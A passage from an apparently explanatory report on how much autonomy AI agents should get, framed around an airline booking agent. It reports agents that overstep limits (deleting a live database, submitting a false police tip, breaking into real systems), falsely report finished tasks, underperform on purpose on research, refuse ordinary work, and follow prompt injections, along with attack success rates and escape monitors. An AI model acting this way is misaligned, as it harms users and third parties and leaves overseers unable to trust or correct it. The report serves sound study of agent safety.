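where xₜ is the number of miles driven, α sets the starting rate, and β is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate. A negative β means that the cars are becoming more reliable. For one company, the counts varied about three times as much as this model expects, so the margin of error on the trend was about 1.7 times wider. An airline should expect similar clusters, because one broken tool can cause many wrong bookings in a day.

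Pan and colleagues keep the four Princeton dimensions and add recoverability, which covers stopping and reversing a failure, and governability, which covers auditing and constraining the system over time. They count it as a success when an agent recognises that it can't support an answer and asks for help. They also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound. That rule will be hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its action.

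The case studies cover self-driving cars, an image classifier and simulated errors in perception, so there is no direct evidence yet that the full programme makes language-model agents more reliable. Counting failures relative to use is still worth doing now, because without it an airline can't tell whether a correction worked.

### Assisting a person and replacing one

The Princeton researchers argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when nobody checks its work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. Coding assistants became popular despite their errors partly because programmers review the code the assistants write.

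A simple calculation shows how far apart the two thresholds can be. Suppose an employee costs an airline $6 per request, the agent costs almost nothing, and a wrong booking costs $200. An unattended agent saves money if it fails on fewer than 3% of requests, so it must succeed on at least 97%. Now suppose an employee spends $2 worth of time checking each booking, catches 90% of the errors, and redoes those requests at the usual $6. The agent then saves money if

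(1 − p)(0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 6) < 4,

which requires a success rate p of only about 84%. If the employee catches just half of the errors, the threshold rises to about 96%, almost as high as with no check. The case for a lower standard therefore depends on how carefully people review the work, and they may become less careful as failures become rarer.

The calculation also assumes that employees don't make mistakes. METR cites research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. An airline that wants to replace an employee should compare the number and cost of the agent's errors with those of the employee's.

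An agent with good discrimination could meet the higher standard on part of the work. Suppose it succeeds on 90 of 100 requests and passes the 15 it is least sure about to an employee. If those 15 include eight of its ten failures, it succeeds on 83 of the remaining 85, or about 98%. The airline could then let the agent handle those 85 unattended, even though its overall success rate is well below 97%.

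### Evidence that would answer the question

Newer models succeed more often on the same tasks, which makes it hard to tell whether they have also become more consistent. Researchers could choose tasks for each model so that it succeeds in about 80% of runs, then compare pass^8. Higher scores for newer models would mean they had become more consistent, while unchanged scores would mean their higher reliability on old tasks came only from those tasks being easier for them. Researchers would also have to report results on a fixed set of tasks, because an airline whose requests don't change needs to know how reliably a model handles those requests.

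To find out how errors accumulate, researchers could build versions of a task with 10, 50 and 100 steps, where each step depends on earlier ones, and compare the success rates with pⁿ, the rate expected if each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p. They could also plant an error, such as a wrong date in the third step, and count how often the agent corrects it before acting on it, for example by cancelling a ticket. This would directly measure r, the share of errors repaired.

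High reliability takes many runs to demonstrate. An agent has to complete 299 independent runs without a failure before an airline can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. For a failure rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. An airline could collect these runs quickly by having the agent propose an action for each real request while an employee makes the booking. But this wouldn't show how the agent recovers from its own mistakes, because the agent never acts. The airline would have to test recovery on a copy of its database, with planted errors.

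## What goes wrong when agents act with little supervision

Even a very reliable agent can do harm. An airline agent that carried out every request correctly would book flights for a customer paying with a stolen credit card. Acceptable autonomy now therefore depends on where harm comes from as well as how often agents fail, because a safeguard against one source of harm may not protect against another.

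| Source of harm | Airline example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error with lasting effects | The agent confuses two passengers with the same surname and cancels the wrong ticket, and someone else takes the seat | More accurate models; actions that the airline can undo |
| Misuse by the user | A customer claims refunds on other people's bookings | Identity checks; models that refuse |
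| Prompt injection by a third party | A document that a passenger forwards contains text telling the agent to send out other travellers' records | Limits on what the agent can read and send |
| Exceeding instructions to finish a task | The booking tool rejects a change, so the agent uses an employee's password that it found in a file | Training models to stop; keeping passwords out of reach |

### Harmful requests from users

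An agent can carry out a fraud that a chatbot could only give advice on. *AgentHarm*, a 2024 benchmark by Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives agents malicious tasks with several steps. According to *Agents of Chaos*, the benchmark measures whether agents refuse these tasks and how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to overcome refusals.

Developers have since replaced the models in the original test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reports that the model refused all 150 prohibited requests in one coding test, but only about 78% of harmful requests in Claude Code and about 88% in a test of computer use. A perfect score in one test is therefore weak evidence of how often a model will refuse harmful requests in another setting.

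Agents also refuse more readily when a request sounds harmful. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after the researcher called it a harmless exercise. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email but forwarded the whole email with the number in it. An airline can't rely on its agent to recognise every harmful request, so its booking system should check who is asking before it releases a record.

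### Why agents follow planted instructions

Prompt injection works because instructions and data reach the model as the same kind of text. For an airline's agent, the company's rules, a passenger's request and the contents of a forwarded document all become tokens in one context window. The harness can label each part, and developers can train the model to give some labels priority. But that priority depends entirely on what the model learned, because no separate mechanism enforces it.

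An agent's policy, π(aₜ | hₜ), depends on a history hₜ that includes every observation, so text from a stranger can change the probability of the next action. The agent can't simply ignore such text, because it has to respond to what its tools return. If a booking tool returns "the date must be in the future", the agent should correct the date, but a planted sentence can look much like that error message.

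*Agents of Chaos* calls prompt injection a structural feature of LLM agents rather than a fixable bug. That is a good reason not to expect a complete solution, but models still differ greatly in how often they follow planted instructions.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in late 2025 in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

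Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, but an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 39%.

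Longer tasks give planted instructions more chances to reach the agent. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 tasks in which agents ran commands, edited code and installed software. Attacks changed the agent's behaviour in 19.6% of runs on average, with rates from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. No model explicitly refused the planted instructions in more than 1% of runs. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are several releases behind those of late 2026, so attacks may succeed less often against current agents.

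The study also compared defences on a set of attacks that were especially likely to succeed. Separate guard models, which screen text for unsafe content, let about 44% of attacks through. Adding warnings and rules to the agent's own prompt reduced the attacks' success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though some models then did worse at their real tasks. An airline would still have to assume that some attacks will succeed, and limit the damage they can do.

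One such limit is Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an agent that works without human supervision should have at most two of three powers: reading untrusted text, accessing private data, and changing things or communicating with outsiders. The airline's agent has all three, because it reads passengers' messages, opens booking records and cancels tickets. Under the rule, the airline should either have a person supervise the agent or remove one of its powers.

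### Two weeks with six agents

*Agents of Chaos*, from February 2026, shows what can happen when agents have few such limits. The researchers set up six agents in OpenClaw, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, a lasting memory and access to Discord, a chat service. They could run any command and rewrite their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

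In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret, then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after the researcher agreed to a drastic alternative, it reset its own email program and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the online mailbox, and the owner could not use the agent's email until he reinstalled the program. An airline agent could make the same kind of mistake by deleting a passenger's whole profile to remove one wrong phone number.

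The same agent also obeyed other people who had no authority over it. It gave one researcher a list of 124 emails, and it sent its contacts a false accusation after another researcher impersonated its owner. After it published researchers' names without permission, one of them rejected each of its apologies as inadequate and made increasingly large demands. The agent agreed to them and eventually promised to leave the server.

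Two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days after a researcher told each to reply to the other. They used about 60,000 tokens, which is very little for an agent. The more serious problem was that neither had a stopping condition, and one had created a permanent background task to check for new messages.

The paper also describes five cases in which the agents resisted. One rejected more than 14 variations of an attack that used fake system commands. Another refused to edit stored emails directly, even though it could access the files. In a third case, two agents correctly rejected a message from someone who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they checked by asking the allegedly compromised Discord account, so they might have reached the same conclusion even if the message had been true.

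Case studies like these can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Eleven failures and five successful defences don't imply a failure rate of 69%, because the researchers were looking for failures and didn't record every attempt that didn't produce one. The software was also at an early stage, and many scheduled tasks didn't run. Some of the failures have simple technical fixes, such as adding the missing tool for deleting email.

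The agents' false reports are harder to dismiss because they would have misled a supervisor who relied on them. In several cases an agent said it had finished a task when it hadn't.

### Scoring success and safety separately

Researchers need controlled tests to measure how often agents do harm. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) provides working imitations of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, documents and file storage. Twenty of the benchmark's 44 tasks measure ordinary success. The other 24 test safety, with scores from −1 to 1. An agent that does nothing gets 0, while one that does harm, such as sending confidential figures to an outsider, gets a negative score.

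The table gives the results for agents run in OpenClaw with instructions for using the services and a set of safety rules. "Safe completion" is the share of safety runs in which the agent did the task without a serious fault.

| Model | Success on ordinary tasks | Unsafe actions | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% |
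| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% |

Li and colleagues conclude that capability and safety don't rise together. Their results are consistent with that, but six models are too few to establish it. The estimated rates of unsafe actions also have wide error ranges, 8% to 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% to 15% for GPT-5.4. The 24 safety tasks were designed to provoke violations, so ordinary office work would probably produce fewer.

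Low rates of unsafe action can also be misleading. Without the instructions and safety rules, the models took unsafe actions in at most 4% of runs, but this was because they did little of anything, completing at most 8% of the ordinary tasks. GPT-5.4's low rate likewise came partly from refusing ordinary work, after it mistook a harmless warning about the test software for an order to stop.

Rules against prompt injection can make an agent ignore genuine instructions. In one task, a legal document prohibited changes to any contracts until the client had been notified. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, found this instruction but treated it as planted. Its safety rules required it to ignore planted instructions, so it changed all five contracts. An airline agent could likewise ignore a genuine note on a booking that reads "do not cancel: medical case".

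### Incidents on real systems

Agents have also caused trouble outside simulations. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported on X that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of an app he was building, although he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would keep development databases separate from live ones, so that an agent's mistakes during development wouldn't affect real data.

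The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". A model can produce a plausible apology whatever the cause, so this is not good evidence about what went wrong. Breunig (2026) makes this point in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* about more recent complaints that Claude was secretly sabotaging users' machine-learning projects, and also warns that an agent that takes too much initiative can look like a saboteur.

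Users had some reason for suspicion because Anthropic had designed Claude Fable 5 to become less effective at some AI research without telling them. Anthropic withdrew the policy after criticism. When a company hides such limits, users can't easily tell them from ordinary errors. Logs of what the agent did and records of the limits in force are better evidence than the agent's own explanation.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, disclosed in October, in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and bypassed restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company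 attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on random web pages and perform them. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip, claiming to have seen someone near the scene. The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

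According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions almost always has gaps like this. If the harness had allowed only reading and clicking links, Claude could not have sent the tip.

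More serious cases occurred in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

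The false description of the environment explains part of the behaviour, but probably not all of it. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a separate test by AISI, the same model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access. In both sets of tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's public products.

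Anthropic considers the behaviour in the four incidents misaligned but narrow. The models kept to their assigned exercises, did not try to hide evidence, and in some cases tried to stop. This is more consistent with going too far to finish a task than with pursuing a goal of their own. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to attack anything. That is plausible for break-ins, but the October cases show that milder forms of persistence also occur in ordinary web tasks.

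Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other incidents and found none as severe. This is reassuring, but it doesn't give a useful failure rate, because most of those runs may never have had access to a real system. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in the second stage of the search, and could have missed the kinds of misconduct that it fails to recognise in its own work.

### How much autonomy people give agents

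Incidents are hard to interpret without knowing how people normally use agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined this in Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

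Experienced users therefore seem to monitor the agent and occasionally correct it, rather than approve its actions in advance. This can work well for code, which a programmer can test and restore. It would work less well for an airline, because an employee who interrupts the agent after it cancels a ticket may be too late to recover the seat. The study also covers only one company's product, and people who use it often may differ from new users in ways besides experience.

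An agent may not act alone even when it has permission to. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could schedule their own work but rarely did. They usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously, and people started most of the agents' actions. Faults in the scheduling software may explain part of this, but the pattern continued after the researchers fixed those faults.

### Restricting autonomy or widening it in stages

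People who want to restrict agents' autonomy can point out that no known defence stops every prompt injection, that some damage is permanent, and that agents sometimes misreport what they have done. On this view, a person should approve every action that affects anyone else until these problems are solved.

People who want to widen autonomy reply that constant approval is expensive and provides little protection once employees stop reading what they approve. Li and colleagues instead propose "graduated licensing", modelled on self-driving cars, in which an agent gains new powers only after it has been tested at each stage. An airline could follow these stages:

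1. The agent proposes each action and an employee carries it out.
2. The agent acts alone when the airline can easily undo the result, such as holding a seat, but needs approval to cancel a ticket or take payment.
3. The agent can also cancel and rebook with the passenger's recorded consent, up to a fixed price and only for that passenger's booking.

In the basic economy example, only two of the agent's four tool calls change a booking, so the second stage would halve the number of approvals. The airline could also make the cancellation safer by holding the new seat first and keeping the old one available for an hour.

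Narrow permissions may matter more than approval. Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewing each request costs the airline $2 and that removing the review adds the following risks.

| Source of harm | Added chance per request | Loss each time | Average cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 3 in 1,000 | $200 | $0.60 |
| Misuse | 2 in 10,000 | $500 | $0.10 |
| Exceeding instructions | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $0.10 |
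| Prompt injection, if the agent can read 10,000 records | 1 in 100,000 | $1,500,000 | $15.00 |
| Prompt injection, if it can read one record | 1 in 100,000 | $150 | $0.0015 |

Removing the review would save $2 per request, but it would cost an average of $15.80 if the agent can access 10,000 records. If the agent can access only one record, the cost would fall to about $0.80, and the airline would save money. The model is equally likely to follow the planted text in both cases, so the difference in cost comes entirely from how many records the agent can access.

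Some experimental evidence suggests that the harness's restrictions affect how often an agent acts unsafely. With the same instructions and rules, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took unsafe actions in 23% of runs in OpenClaw and 33% in Gemini CLI. OpenClaw blocks commands unless they are on a short list, while Gemini CLI's safety checks let actions through when the checks themselves fail. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference in design, but they found it with only one model and didn't vary the restrictions separately from the rest of the harness.

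A harness can also check actions before they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. An airline could use a similar check to stop an agent from opening the records of passengers who aren't part of the conversation.

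Current evidence favors widening autonomy in stages for narrow tasks whose actions can be undone. The case for restriction is much stronger when an agent reads strangers' messages, holds private data and can run any command, like the agents in *Agents of Chaos*. A good record in everyday use alone does not justify giving such an agent more freedom, because it may never have faced a determined attacker.

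### Liability and official guidance

When an agent does harm, several parties may share responsibility. In the case of the reset email account, *Agents of Chaos* lists the person who made the request, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the harness and the company that trained the model. The paper doesn't decide between them. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) finds that research on agents rarely connects accountability and human oversight with technical design. The connection matters because an airline, for example, can't establish who approved a cancellation if its harness doesn't record approvals.

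Courts and legislators have begun to settle who is liable when an AI system causes harm. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. The ruling and the law make it harder for a company to blame its agent, but neither determines how a company and its software supplier should divide the cost.

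Official guidance mostly favours limiting agents and naming the people responsible for them. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and data and to require human approval at important points. In February, NIST announced an initiative on standards for agents that prioritises identity, authorisation and security. Better identity checks would have helped against the researcher who impersonated an agent's owner, but they wouldn't stop an agent from following instructions planted in a document that its real owner asked it to read.

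### What would settle the question

An airline could test different degrees of autonomy by assigning requests at random to three groups on a copy of its booking system. In the first group, an employee would approve every action. In the second, an employee would approve only irreversible actions, and in the third, the agent would act alone with narrow permissions. The airline would count harm from each of the four sources separately, along with costs, delays and wrongly refused requests. It would also plant some wrong proposals to see how many the employees catch. If employees caught as many when they approved only irreversible actions as when they approved everything, there would be little reason to require approval for every action.

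Prompt injection needs a separate test, because even a very long run of requests without an incident would be little evidence of safety against an attacker who changes tactics. It would be better to pay skilled attackers to target the copy, give them the same time and information for each set of permissions, and measure both how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

Researchers also need companies to report incidents along with how many runs had access to real systems, what permissions the agents had and whether a person was supervising. If newer models caused less harm from all four sources under the same permissions and attacks, that would be a good reason to give agents more autonomy. If only honest errors became rarer, airlines could drop some routine checks but should keep strict limits on what their agents can read, send and cancel.
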